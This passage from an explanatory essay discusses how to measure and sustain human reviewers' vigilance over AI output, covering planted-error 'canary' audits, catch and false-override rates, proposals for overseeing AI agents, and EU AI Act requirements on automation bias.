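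A planted error can cause harm if nobody catches it, so whoever runs the audit must withdraw it before it affects a patient or customer. In medicine, it may be safer to use old cases with known outcomes. Reviewing 93 planted errors at five minutes each takes about eight hours of staff time, and creating and checking them will probably take longer. A large hospital can easily spare that time, but it would be a serious burden for a small clinic.

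Staff should know that the organisation plants errors, even if they don't know where. If managers punish people for each miss, their safest response is to reject anything doubtful, which would improve the catch rate but waste many of the AI's right answers. Publishing the false override rate, the share of right answers that staff reject, beside the catch rate would expose this.

### Proposals for overseeing agents

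Mitchell and colleagues recommend testing people who oversee AI agents with planted errors, which they call canaries. They propose that someone who misses a canary could take a break, move to other work or be retrained. They also suggest that overseers regularly do their underlying job without AI, rotate between tasks and share long periods of oversight in shifts. The person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from its approval, and employers should remove output targets that discourage careful review.

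Mitchell and colleagues propose these remedies but have not tested them in trials. Older research supports some of them. Bainbridge also recommended regular manual work, and the vigilance experiments suggest that people need breaks during long periods of monitoring. Unaided practice would also provide the baseline for accuracy without AI. But the colonoscopy studies give only weak evidence of lasting skill loss, so it is unclear how much practice people need.

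Acting on a single missed canary would interrupt reviewers too often. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 60 percent would be sent on a break or for retraining after four in every ten canaries. Five misses in a row would be a much stronger sign of trouble, since such a reviewer would miss all of any given five canaries only about 1 percent of the time.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that employers track signs such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that a measure can lose its value once people try to improve their scores on it. These are good reasons to report results by team and to limit who can see individual records.

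### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on the system's output, a tendency the article calls automation bias. They must also be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it gave most high-risk systems until August 2026 to comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the deadline to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

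Article 14 does not set a minimum catch rate or require organisations to plant errors. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard by itself, since Skitka's best-instructed students still made errors. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka's students did not do measurably better in pairs, but those pairs worked together, and two people who judge separately may do better.

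Article 15 of the Act does require developers of high-risk systems to state how accurate the AI is. That figure doesn't show how accurate the AI's users will be, and stating overall accuracy did little to help the people guessing incomes.

Company policies are mostly voluntary. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models, and that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some such practices into law. A promise of human review in such a plan means little unless the company has measured how often reviewers catch problems. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands shows that a company can measure this.
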